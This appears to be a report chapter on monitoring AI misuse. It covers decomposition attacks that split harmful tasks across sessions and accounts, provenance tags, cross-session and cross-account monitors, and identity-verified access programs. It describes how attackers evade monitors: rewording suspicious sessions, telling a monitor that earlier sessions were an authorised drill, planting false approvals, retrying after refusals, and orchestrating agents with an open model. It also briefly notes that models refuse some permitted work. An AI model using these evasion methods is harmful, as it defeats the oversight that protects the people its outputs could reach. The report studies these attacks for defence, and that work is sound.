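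The danger was greater for plugins that updated automatically. Trent (2026) writes in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that Claude Code and Codex updated plugins this way by default, so an attacker could replace a harmless installed plugin without any action by the user. AIR built working demonstrations in May and reported the flaw in June. Anthropic fixed it in Claude Code 2.1.179, and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot when AIR published its findings, and Google retired Gemini CLI instead of fixing it.

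### When every file has a label

Cautious rules for combining labels have a cost that grows over time. Suppose that 2% of a company's files are restricted, and each new document draws on ten different files chosen at random. The share of new documents that inherit a restriction is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

If agents then write further documents that each draw on ten of those, the share rises to

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

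Real files overlap, so restrictions would spread more slowly than this, but they would still spread. If nearly everything has a label, the labels don't help in deciding what to stop. Staff who have to approve every email will probably start approving them without looking.

Many inherited labels are unnecessary because the agent read a file but did not use it. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) introduces NeuroTaint, a tool that checks the records of an agent's work for sources that actually influenced its actions. In 140 test cases where a source had no effect on the later action, FIDES raised 94 false alarms and NeuroTaint raised one. NeuroTaint also found 37 of 40 real but indirect influences, while FIDES found 17. But NeuroTaint was wrong in all 14 cases designed to make it fail by using several sources on overlapping topics, while FIDES was wrong in nine of them.

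*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead examines a model's attention, the part of its internal calculation that brings information from the prompt into the answer. In calls to models from open-source programs, 12% to 14% of the inputs had no visible effect on the output. That share is small for one call, but the unnecessary labels from these inputs accumulate as each output becomes input to the next call. In a test on a small agent under attack, the researchers' tool removed half of the unnecessary labels, and a policy based on the remaining labels still blocked all 34 harmful actions.

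Removing labels brings back some risk. Sightline lets an operator choose roughly what share of real influences it may miss, such as 1%, but the guarantee holds only on average and only if new work resembles the examples used to set the tool up. An attacker has a strong incentive to make the work differ from those examples. A company could sensibly use such a tool to reduce false alarms about routine documents while keeping every label on its most sensitive data.

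### Copies and private computers

An employee can remove a tag by retyping the figures from the summary into a new document. Copying between systems can also remove tags by accident. In DecompBench, the agents moved data among several services, and a rule applied at the end would work only if every service preserved the tags. A company could treat every untagged file as restricted, but that would delay ordinary files from customers and suppliers.

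Provenance tags are least useful when the attacker owns the artifact store. The operators behind GTG-1002 and the toolkit that Cisco Talos studied had no reason to keep a record that might stop their next session. A signature can reveal that someone has altered a tag, but an attacker who owns the store can delete the tag altogether. Tags therefore protect a company's own data better than they prevent a determined outsider from using an agent.

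### False purposes and private ones

A recorded purpose is only what somebody told the agent. The fraudster who saved a note that every target was approved could also have written a false purpose into a request, and the tag would have contained it word for word. Someone who splits up a harmful task doesn't need to lie, because the tags on the resulting files would mostly contain reasonable, ordinary requests.

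Tags should therefore give more weight to what the software can observe, such as which database an agent read, which account made the request and where the result went. Those facts can mislead if someone has stolen an account, but a user can't change them just by rewording a request. Tags should still record the purpose, since this can help honest workers catch mistakes. If Monday's tag shows that the summary is for the sales team, an employee who is about to send it to someone else on Thursday may notice the mistake.

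A record of why a file was made can be more sensitive than the file itself. An employee might mention a diagnosis when asking for a summary of the sick-leave policy. The summary contains only the policy, but if the file were tagged with the full request, the diagnosis would go wherever the file went. A manager's request for a list of salaries might reveal planned redundancies in the same way.

A company can reduce this risk by putting a reference number in the tag and keeping the request itself in a log that only the monitor and a few investigators can open. The log would then be a central record of what employees wanted and why, which would be useful to a thief or an intrusive manager. Deleting entries after 30 days, for example, would limit the damage from a leak, but if a person waited 31 days between steps, the monitor could no longer look up why the first file was made.

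## Monitors that compare sessions and accounts

Provenance tags give little protection when the attacker controls the artifact store. But every request to a commercial model passes through the provider's servers, and the provider can use those requests to rebuild the missing history. It can catch more attacks by comparing more sessions and accounts, but it then has to store more about its users and will link more of them by mistake.

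### One conversation

The simplest stateful monitor follows a single conversation and judges each new user request together with the earlier ones. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, introduces a test set for such monitors called DecomposedHarm. It has 4,634 tasks covering agent work, image generation and question answering, each with a version split into steps that look harmless.

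The split tasks succeeded against GPT-4o 87% of the time on average. A small monitoring model with a carefully written prompt reached a defence success rate of 93%. It did better than Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini, while cutting costs by 90% and delay by 50%. It remained effective when the researchers mixed many random tasks into the conversation. They describe such a defence as "surprisingly easy", which is plausible when the monitor only has to read steps that are all in one place.

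However, DecomposedHarm credits any alert on a harmful task up to the step at which the goal becomes achievable, so a monitor can score well by flagging a harmless opening request. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) turns the agent tasks into full transcripts with simulated tools and marks a window in each harmful one, from when the agent first commits to something harmful to when it carries out the final goal. In one transcript, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. An alert at message 1 would interrupt work that still looks innocent, and one at message 71 would be too late to keep the data from the attacker.

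The researchers tested 17 monitor set-ups. Their preferred kind, which judges the agent's actions, scored 0.95 at separating harmful transcripts from harmless ones, where 0.5 is chance. But all 17 were poor at raising their first alert inside the window for split tasks, even though the median window was ten messages.

Giving a monitor more history does not necessarily help. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent spread a hidden task over several code changes. Monitors that were just given more history missed the task, and only a monitor that tracked how suspicious signs built up caught it.

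A monitor tied to one conversation also loses its record when the session ends, so in DecompBench it would have received each request without a record of the earlier ones.

### One user's requests

A provider can attach the record to an account instead. Alongside their 50 biology questions, Brown and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. The first was a rolling window, in which a guard model reads up to about 100 of the user's latest requests. This worked when around half of the requests were harmful. When most were harmless, the harmless requests pushed the important ones out of the window.

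The second was a buffer of up to 30 requests from the user's whole history. A guard model scores each request separately for how suspicious it looks, and the buffer keeps the highest-scoring requests rather than the most recent. When a new request arrives, a model reads the buffer and decides whether the user is attempting misuse. If so, the provider refuses that user's later requests.

The researchers tested this on histories of 10 to 400 requests. With Llama 3 70B reading the buffer, the detection score rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for users. A score of 0.86 means the monitor would rank a randomly chosen attacker above a randomly chosen honest user 86% of the time. With a much smaller Llama Guard model they had trained on similar attacks, the score rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Finding a pattern across 30 requests seems to require a more capable model than labelling one request.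 With both models, false alarms still increased considerably when harmful requests made up a small share of the history.

The buffer also works only if each part of an attack looks at least slightly suspicious. Among a few hundred office requests, the requests to summarise customer records and to send the weekly file would probably not rank in the 30 most suspicious. If two different employees made them, the requests would be in separate buffers anyway.

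### Matching requests by purpose

A provider can also search all its stored requests for ones that seem to belong to the same task. Ordinary search tools are poorly suited to this because they match requests by topic, so they could easily miss the link between the battery and motor questions in the robot example.

Liao and colleagues, who compared how useful different models' answers to split questions were, also built a search tool for this purpose. The tool is a small model with 22 million parameters that turns each request into a vector, a list of numbers that works like a position on a map. It was trained to place parts of the same task close together and parts of different tasks further apart. When a new request arrives, the tool finds the stored requests with the nearest vectors, and a guard model judges the new and stored requests together.

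The researchers tested the tool on tasks from DecomposedHarm that were not used in its training. When they reworded a request, the tool's top ten results included 64.9% of the other parts of the same task. The best standard search model found 58.8%, despite being more than 25 times as large.

The guard model Llama 3.1 8B detected 49.5% of the harmful requests when it received one related request from the search and 76.5% when it received five. This rose only to 77.5% when all five were genuine parts of the same task, with no search errors. A larger guard model, Qwen3-14B, produced fewer false positives but detected only 58.5% of the harmful requests.

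About 91% of the requests that Llama labelled harmful in the five-request test were in fact harmful. That share would be much lower in ordinary traffic, where harmful tasks are far rarer.

Requests on similar topics made the search harder than the size of the collection did. Among 50,000 requests from real chatbot users, the closest match came from the right task 95.7% of the time. This fell to 77.2% when the researchers added, for each test item, five requests on similar topics but with different purposes. In the hardest version of the test, the five search models found the right match for 51% to 62% of the harmful requests and 88% to 96% of the harmless ones.

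The people whose requests most resemble an attacker's are often professionals in the same field. A guard model that receives a chemist's question together with a stranger's could infer a plan that neither of them has. Liao and colleagues acknowledge this risk and present their method as a way to choose cases for review, not as a complete defence.

### Matching without a guard model

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster system for a provider that cannot reliably tell who sent each request. It uses two small encoders, which are models that turn text into vectors. One captures a request's literal meaning, and the other has learned to capture its purpose.

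The researchers trained the second encoder to pull together the parts of each harmful task, using harmless requests only as examples to push away. A version that also pulled together the parts of harmless tasks performed far worse.

For each new request, TwinGate first checks whether its literal meaning nearly matches that of an earlier request. If it does, the system reuses the earlier verdict. Otherwise, it compares the request's purpose vector zₜ with every stored purpose vector zⱼ and blocks the request if

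max (zₜ · zⱼ) > τ

The product is larger when two vectors point in similar directions, and τ is a threshold that the operator sets. The first part of an attack normally passes because it has no related request to match. In one test, the first blocked request was number 2.65 on average, so an attacker would already have received one or two answers.

TwinGate blocked at least one part of 76% of attacks, while blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. A monitor that used a language model to read a window of recent requests blocked more than 10% of harmless ones. Attackers who knew exactly how TwinGate worked succeeded at most 18% of the time, compared with about 99% when there was no defence. One reason is that their failed attempts stayed in TwinGate's history and made later ones easier to match.

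The formula does not require the earlier request to have been harmful. TwinGate relies on its training to keep harmless requests apart, and when that fails, it can block someone because of a stranger's legitimate question. The check for repeated requests prevents many of these errors, since many people ask nearly the same thing. But it can also repeat a mistake, because after TwinGate wrongly blocks a question, it applies the same verdict to later copies.

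TwinGate handled more than 1,700 requests a second on four graphics processors, or about 147 million a day. At that volume, even a low error rate would affect many people. Wrongly blocking 0.2% of requests would mean about 290,000 mistakes a day.

### An attack spread across accounts

Some of the researchers behind the user buffer later studied agents that divide an attack among accounts. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) first built such an attack to test their defence. An open model, gpt-oss-120b, received a hacking exercise and gave narrow engineering tasks to GPT-5.2 agents, each with a fresh context. Their results were stored in a database. On a set of difficult exercises, the open model solved none alone but 36.7% to 40.0% when supervising the stronger agents.

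A standard monitor, which read one agent's context at a time, caught this attack only about a fifth as often as earlier kinds of agent attack. The agents could also take more than twice as many actions before the first alert, and by then they had often completed most of the attack. When an attack was instead split up within one conversation, the monitor typically caught it while the agent was still gaining access.

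The new monitor adds a shared memory to the standard one and handles each request in four steps:

1. The standard monitor gives the request and its context a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. An encoder turns the context into a vector.
3. The system compares the vector with the centre of each existing cluster of similar contexts. It adds the context to the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
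4. If the evidence is strong enough, a language model reads the request alongside the most suspicious related contexts from other sessions and decides whether to refuse it.

Most requests never reach the language model. The system calls it when a request looks suspicious but not bad enough to refuse outright, or when a cluster has collected several moderately suspicious contexts. Suppose the provider refuses any request that scores above 0.8 and reviews any cluster whose five highest scores add up to more than 2. Five contexts scoring 0.5 would each pass alone, but their total of 2.5 would trigger a review.

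Clustering also saves computing power, because the system compares each new context with a limited number of cluster centres rather than every stored transcript. For about 99% of traffic, the delay stayed close to the standard monitor's. The rest had to wait for the language model.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues tested detection by hiding attacks in harmless coding and web sessions. In the table, an attack counts as caught if the monitor refused any part of it. The rows for 100 harmless conversations compare the monitors first at the same false positive rate, then at the same detection rate.

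| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught (%) | Harmless conversations refused (%) |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0 | 2.72 |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2 | 2.35–3.09 |
| 100 | Standard | 55 | 1.47 |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8 | 1.47 |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0 | 9.01 |
| 100 | Across accounts | 85.0 | 4.30 |

The standard monitor did much better here than the earlier comparison suggests. That comparison used only difficult exercises, so "a fifth as often" is not a general detection rate.

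The new monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier. In one comparison with 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the measured time to detection fell from 37.2 harmful steps to 25.4. This measure counts a missed attack at its full length, so part of the improvement comes from catching more attacks rather than catching the same ones sooner.

According to the researchers, the advantage narrows but persists as harmless traffic grows very large. Their largest example had 27,200 harmless conversations and 272 harmful ones. At a false positive rate of 1.47%, the monitor would refuse about 400 of the harmless conversations. A real provider would probably have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. The monitor might also refuse a higher share of honest security testers' work, because their requests resemble the attacks more than most of the coding and web tasks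 in the test do.

Six people then spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor. They found that it sometimes put parts of one attack into separate clusters, and that ambiguous examples stayed in its memory too long and caused false alarms. The researchers changed the monitor to compare each request with several related clusters and remove duplicate evidence. An attacker who works hard to disguise the tasks can still complete part of an attack.

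During the exercise, the monitor also unexpectedly caught ordinary jailbreaks that had nothing to do with splitting a task, because people reused variants of the same jailbreak in different sessions and accounts. The rate at which it flagged requests rose as related activity built up in other sessions, but within a single conversation the rate stopped rising after about 8,000 tokens.

The weekly file would probably get past this monitor too, because neither request would look suspicious enough to help trigger a review.

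### What each monitor remembers

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* tests whether it is safest to give a monitor everything. Its benchmark has 26 types of attack and 28 harmless histories. Half of the harmless histories are hard cases that resemble attacks, such as a long series of routine approvals followed by one more request for approval.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as three monitors. One judged each session separately, and another read the full log of messages in order. The third read only a buffer of 50 messages that a program had ranked as the most surprising.

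In the original attacks, at least one session looked suspicious on its own. For a harder version, another model reworded the suspicious sessions so they would pass the single-session monitor, but kept concrete details such as file paths and web addresses.

| Monitor | Original attacks caught (of 26) | Reworded attacks caught (of 26) | Ordinary harmless histories flagged (of 14) | Hard harmless histories flagged (of 14) |
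|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One session at a time | 26 | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Full log | 23 | 13 | 0 | 7 |
| Buffer of 50 messages | 25 | 19 | 0 | 3 |

The single-session monitor detected all the original attacks, but it also flagged 12 of the 28 harmless histories. Giving the monitor the full log reduced false alarms but did not improve detection. The log never filled more than 14.8% of the model's context window, so the model had all the evidence but overlooked some of it among the harmless messages. In six of the reworded attacks, the single-session monitor found a problem that the full-log monitor missed.

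The full-log monitor caught five of the 12 reworded attacks that the single-session monitor missed. No single session looked wrong in these five, but they left traces, such as a repeated tool call or user identifier, in several places.

The buffer caught two attacks that both other monitors missed. It also missed one that the full log caught. In that attack, the attacker changed identity between sessions, and the buffer dropped the reworded messages because they no longer seemed surprising enough to keep. Five attacks escaped all three monitors. In one of them, several agents coordinated without any message that stated the plan.

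These differences are uncertain because there were only 26 attacks. On reworded attacks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 86% for the buffer and from about 32% to 68% for the full log. The histories are synthetic, all the monitors used one company's models, and nobody tuned their prompts. The results are a reason to select evidence carefully, but they can't show how well a 50-message buffer would work for a real provider.

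A monitor that reads old sessions also reads whatever an attacker wrote in them. Some of the benchmark's attacks end with a message telling the monitor that the earlier sessions were an authorised drill. Withdrawing the alert counts as a failure, because the monitor cannot check the claim. Testers also tried to mislead Brown, Bhargav and colleagues' monitor with false approvals and false classifier results, and it caught them in 528 of 644 sessions (82%).

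### Stored requests and mistaken links

Deleting old requests helps a patient attacker, just as it does with the log behind provenance tags. Operators may delete them to protect privacy or because storage is limited. In TwinGate's tests, one 40-gigabyte graphics processor could hold vectors for about six million requests. At 1,000 requests a second, it would fill up in about 100 minutes.

A provider can add hardware, but Sun and colleagues also reduced the storage needed by merging similar old requests into a single vector. In tests on attacks whose parts were as far apart as possible, detection stayed close to that of a system with unlimited storage when there was room for only a quarter of the requests, but fell noticeably at 15%.

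The monitors also differ in what data they have to keep. TwinGate can make its decisions from vectors and past verdicts, without the original text. That exposes less if someone steals the database, but makes a decision hard to explain to a user who appeals. The monitor that compares accounts has to keep suspicious contexts for its language model to read, and an agent's context can contain private code, passwords or customer records.

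Removing names and reporting only on groups may not be enough to protect people. Anthropic's Clio system, now called Anthropic Insights, groups similar chats to study how people use Claude and tries to remove personal details from its summaries. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack on a local copy of Clio that contained synthetic medical chats. The attacker was an outsider who could add chats and read the summaries. Knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom, the attacker recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the targeted chats.

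Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring better filtering and tighter access. In August 2026 it reported that outside testers had been unable to re-identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues respond that the testers did not consider the case in which researchers, or people they know, add chats to the system. A misuse monitor that only allows or refuses requests reveals less than Clio, but one that writes reports about groups of users could leak information in a similar way.

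The harm from a mistaken link depends on what the provider does next. TwinGate and the monitor that compares accounts block a single request, which the user may be able to reword. The user buffer blocks all later requests, so one error could stop someone from working. A provider could have a person review each case before blocking an account, but to decide whether several users are working together, the reviewer would have to read all of their conversations.

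## When sessions cannot be linked to one person

Even a reviewer who reads every conversation may be unable to tell whether several accounts belong to the same attacker. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a person who sends each part of a harmful task from a separate account that the provider cannot link to the others, then combines the answers on a private computer. Two of the researchers had earlier helped build TwinGate, a monitor for this kind of traffic. The team now argues that a monitor relying on requests alone can't reliably stop such a person without also blocking many honest users, at least if the attacker can try again after a refusal.

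### Who holds the answers

The argument depends on the difference between a linkable group and an access coalition. A linkable group is a set of requests the provider can connect, for example because they came from one account. An access coalition is a set of requests whose answers all reach the same party. Monitors work with linkable groups, but whether an attack succeeds depends on the access coalition.

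One person with four unconnected accounts forms four linkable groups but only one access coalition. When a reseller lets a dozen strangers use one account, they form one linkable group and a dozen access coalitions. A monitor that keeps a separate record for each account will miss the person with four accounts, and may mistake the strangers' unrelated jobs for one suspicious project. Pooling every account's requests would combine those from the four accounts, but it would also mix in everyone else's.

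### Two worlds with the same requests

Suppose a harmful task needs three answers, A, B and C, and the provider would normally give any one of them to anybody.

1. Three accounts ask for A, B and C. The provider receives the text of each request, the account details and the time.
2. In one world, the accounts belong to three strangers who each need one answer for honest work. In the other, one attacker owns all three accounts and combines the answers elsewhere.
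3. Everything that reaches the provider is identical in the two worlds, so a monitor that relies on it makes the same decisions in both.
4. If the monitor allows all three requests, the attack succeeds in the second world. If it blocks any of them, it refuses an honest person in the first.

Judging the requests better doesn't make up for not knowing who will share the answers. Sun and colleagues give their ideal monitor the full history of requests, unlimited computing power and an exact list of what each answer would contribute to a harmful task, so no real monitor with the same evidence can do better. Examining the model's draft answers or internal activity wouldn't help either, because these come from the same requests and add no information about who will share the answers.

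A provider can still block accounts based on probability. If nearly every trio of accounts like this one belonged to an attacker, blocking them would be sensible. How well this works depends on how closely honest users' requests resemble an attacker's.

### Familiar and unfamiliar accounts

The hardest case for the provider is one in which honest people ask for the same things as the attacker, and every request comes from an unfamiliar account. An attack fails if one necessary answer is missing, so the cheapest defence is to block whichever part of each task the fewest honest people want. Let D be the number of honest requests for those parts, added up over all the harmful tasks, and let B be the number of honest requests that the provider is willing to block. If the attacker gets one attempt at each part, the lowest attack success rate that the ideal monitor can guarantee for every task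 is

max(0, 1 − B/D)

In the researchers' data, stopping every attack would mean blocking 1,998 of 11,393 honest requests, or 17.5%. A provider willing to block only 1% of honest requests, about 114, could not guarantee an attack success rate below 94%.

The result is different if honest users keep returning under accounts that the provider recognises, because the monitor can then let those accounts through and block any new account's first request for a critical part. When all the honest requests for each part came from one stable group, this rule stopped all single-attempt attacks and blocked only about 0.8% of honest requests.

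Real traffic probably falls between these extremes. Sun and colleagues sampled random groupings of the honest requests and applied the rule against new accounts, with wrongful blocking held at 1%. The attack success rate had a median of 80% and was between 36% and 91% in nine out of ten groupings. Public data don't show who owns several accounts or who shares answers, so they can't be used to determine which grouping is realistic. This leaves a lot of uncertainty about how well a monitor would do against an attacker who tried only once.

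### Repeated attempts

Light blocking does little even without retries. If a service blocks each of four necessary requests 1% of the time, independently, the chance that all four pass is

0.99⁴ ≈ 96%

Blocking each request half the time would cut the attacker's chance of getting all four parts to about 6%. But if the attacker can make five attempts at each part, the chance of getting any one part is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%, and the chance of getting all four is about 88%. Honest people who want the same things would also have half their requests refused.

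Retries also remove the advantage of familiar accounts. In the favourable grouping with wrongful blocking still capped at 1%, the attack success rate rose from zero with one attempt to 37% with two and 92% with sixteen. A new account raises suspicion only on its first attempt, and the provider can't treat retries as proof of guilt because honest users also try again after a refusal.

The attacker also learns more from each decision than the provider does, because the attacker sees which requests pass, while the provider doesn't learn whether a block stopped an attack or an honest user. In the researchers' simulations, an automated attacker that learned only from these decisions succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one that never changed its approach.

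The simulated monitors did not adapt. TwinGate's memory of failed attempts helped in its own tests, but is less useful when sessions cannot be linked to one person, because it would also match honest people who ask for the same thing.

### Ninety-one tasks and ten policies

To test real monitors, Sun and colleagues wrote synthetic hacking tasks and ran the resulting code only in a sandbox. They kept only tasks that two commercial models refused outright. An open Qwen model with its refusals removed also had to fail the task alone but complete it with a commercial service's answers to separate, permissible requests. Of 491 tasks, 262 qualified. The main test used the 91 that had enough honest requests for every part.

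Those 91 tasks need 365 operations, small pieces of functionality that a program can test. The 11,393 honest requests ask for the same operations in innocent settings, and the researchers ran the answers to check that they did the same job. They also used 1.5 million unrelated requests as background traffic. A monitor could block at most 1% of the matched honest requests and 0.5% of the unrelated ones.

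The ten policies ranged from no defence to a privileged monitor that had an exact list of which request supplied which operation. The table gives results for seven of these policies, as percentages, when the attacker had one attempt at each part. The last two columns cover task families that the researchers had not used to train or tune any defence.

| Policy | Attacks succeeding, main test | Matched honest requests blocked | Attacks succeeding, unseen families | Matched honest requests blocked |
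|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No defence | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Granite Guardian, one request at a time | 100 | 0 | 99.0 | 0.3 |
| TwinGate | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Clustering across accounts | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Running summary plus the new request | 97.6 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 64.7 |
| Language model with task descriptions | 94.4 | 1.4 | 48.6 | 19.0 |
| Exact list of operations, all accounts pooled | 0 | 22.3 | 0 | 25.5 |

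No policy stopped the attacks while staying within both limits. In the main test, the best policy within the limits stopped 2.4% of attacks. On the unseen families, attacks against policies within the limits succeeded at least 99% of the time on the first attempt and always by the second.

The 99% figure applies when many honest users want the same operations. When each attack request had only one matched honest request, attacks succeeded on the first attempt 40% of the time against the running summary and 65% of the time against another monitor. With five attempts, those rates rose to 84% and 100%.

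TwinGate caught most attacks in its developers' own tests, but the harmless requests in the new test are much harder to tell apart from attacks because they ask for exactly what the attacker needs. The researchers also used the public version of TwinGate without retraining it on these coding tasks.

Five of the eight monitors scored between 0.97 and 0.99 out of 1 at separating requests that supplied one of the operations from unrelated traffic. But they could not tell which of those requests had answers that would go to an attacker. None of the policies within the limits reliably blocked attack requests more often than the matching honest ones.

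That last finding is partly a result of the test's design. The researchers rotated the attacker's role among the matched requests, so a monitor could not identify the attacker from the wording. They reason that an attacker can use any wording an honest person might. Real attackers are often less careful, so a monitor may catch more of them than it did in this test. The test also counts an attack as successful once the attacker has been allowed every part, even if the assembled program would fail.

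### Evidence from outside the requests

The proof covers only what a monitor can work out from requests, account records and other data that the service already links to them. It does not cover independent evidence about who someone is, what they have permission to do, where a file came from or what happened when a program ran.

A company whose agents share a folder has more of this evidence than a chatbot provider. In the weekly file example, the parts are combined in the company's own storage, where lineage tags could connect Monday's summary with Thursday's email. The mail system also records where the summary went. The company knows its staff by name, so an employee who is refused can't easily try again as a new user. The drawback is that the company must keep detailed records of its employees' work.

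Providers can also limit the model output that users have available to combine. Under the rules for Claude's restricted cybersecurity models, a security firm can apply to run a managed service in which its own staff operate the model. Customers receive finished work that the staff have reviewed, and never write prompts or see the raw output. This makes it harder for a customer to collect useful fragments, but it requires human labour and rules out customers who want to use the model directly.

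Checking each answer with a guard model before release can keep plainly harmful text from the user. But the check delays the answer, and nothing in the answer shows who will share it.

### Restricted access to Mythos

A provider can try to create the favourable grouping by verifying the people who need sensitive help. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, but security and biomedical users have to apply for Mythos. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that safeguards on the company's generally available models block most cyber work. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that OpenAI similarly gives unrestricted access to its cyber models only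 to vetted researchers, government partners and companies.

This changes the trade-off in Sun and colleagues' model. Many honest professionals work from accounts that the provider has already checked, so it can block more requests from everyone else with less harm to honest work. Getting a new identity also takes time and evidence. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the current guide for applicants, requires rejected applicants to wait seven days before applying again.

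The program has three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.2.

| Tier | Main purpose | Who can apply | Maximum number of users | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks and analysing malware | Individuals and organisations | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks that test security | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
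| Specialized Access | Testing critical infrastructure | Organisations | 25 | None set |

An in-house team applying for Red Team Access must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This confirmation is still the applicant's word, but it is better evidence than a note in an agent's memory that every target is approved. Anthropic also asks for public or documentary evidence of the team's work, and a verified company has more to lose by lying than an anonymous account.

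These checks exclude some honest people. A small testing firm without the usual accreditations has to be at least a year old and employ two or more certified testers. An independent researcher can't apply for Red Team Access. Approved users may still run into refusals during permitted work. Anthropic also reviews applications for the most sensitive tier in collaboration with the US government, which gives the government a say in who can use the model.

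The program also creates privacy risks. It normally requires Anthropic to retain data to look for misuse, although some organisations have exemptions. A security team's requests may describe unfixed flaws in its own systems, so the stored requests would be valuable to a thief.

Individuals also have to prove who they are with a physical government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. Persona Identities, an outside contractor, holds the images, and Anthropic can view them when needed, such as during an appeal. Anthropic promises not to train its models on this data, but TechRadar reported in April 2026 that some users were worried about how the company might store and use it. The check doesn't accept digital driving licences or temporary paper documents. People without a suitable ID can't pass it, and a dissident with good reason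 to stay anonymous may be unwilling to take it.

Restricting cyber work also does little to stop the parts of an attack that look like ordinary programming. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, and a safeguard that refused every request for a common programming function would make it useless to developers.

### Stolen keys and resold accounts

Identity checks establish who opened an account, but someone else may be using it later. In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic describes a criminal market in API keys, the secret codes that let software use a model, and in session tokens, which keep a user signed in. A thief can resell a stolen key or use it to run attacks at the owner's expense and under the owner's name. In the cases the report describes, the keys came from customers' systems, not Anthropic's.

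GTG-50029, a French-speaking hacktivist, ran a campaign against European political organisations for a month using only stolen keys, so the hacktivist's traffic was mixed with that of the keys' legitimate owners. A monitor that kept one record per account would have combined the two, and the monitor that refuses all later requests from a suspicious user could have cut off a legitimate owner.

Reselling an account to unrelated customers causes a similar problem. In a biology case, Anthropic traced one account to a reseller with more than a dozen such customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer used Claude to write a grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox. A monitor that kept one record for the account would have evaluated that application together with the other customers' requests.

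Organised groups can also create accounts in bulk. In a campaign to copy Claude's abilities, which Anthropic attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, Anthropic counted nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts in the first of two pools. When it banned those accounts, the traffic quickly moved to the second pool. The campaign was meant to train other models, not to split up a harmful task, but it suggests that a well-funded attacker could obtain far more accounts than the four or six such a task might need.

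Checking identity documents makes this harder but not impossible. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, used automated tools to get past identity checks on financial exchanges and online marketplaces, and also took over sessions from victims who had just completed a genuine check. These were not Anthropic's checks, but the case shows how someone else can use a real person's verified identity.

Bans have a similar weakness. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave researchers in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions registered to new identities. Some of the platform's traffic also went through a service that did not retain data, so there were no stored requests from it to compare.

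Stronger account security helps with some of this. Defense Access currently requires API keys to expire within seven days, and will stop accepting static or long-lived keys on 15 December 2026. A thief then has to keep stealing new keys, though some malware already collects each new login from an infected computer. OpenAI offers its users discounted physical security keys, which make it much harder to steal an account through a fake login page. Neither measure stops a customer from willingly sharing access.

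Access restrictions also stopped GTG-50020, which tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released and failed each time.

### Models on private machines

None of these account controls apply to an open-weight model running on someone's own computer. The attacker in Sun and colleagues' experiment used such a model to divide each task into parts. The model couldn't complete the tasks alone, so the attacker sent every part to a commercial service. An attacker with a more capable open model would need to send less to the service, and its provider would have less evidence to compare.

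Some people already send requests to whichever model will answer them. The operator Anthropic banned in May had modified the platform so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. That arrangement still relied on other companies' services, which could have kept their own records. If someone runs an open-weight model on a private machine, no company receives the request or has an account to ban.

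Refusing attackers access to a model can still leave them with worse help. In another of Anthropic's cases, a researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because the safeguards on stronger models blocked this work. Anthropic estimates that the help was mainly clerical and much less than a stronger model could have given. The benefit of such restrictions depends on how far the restricted model is ahead of the best model people can run privately, but honest users lose some access and privacy however large that gap is.
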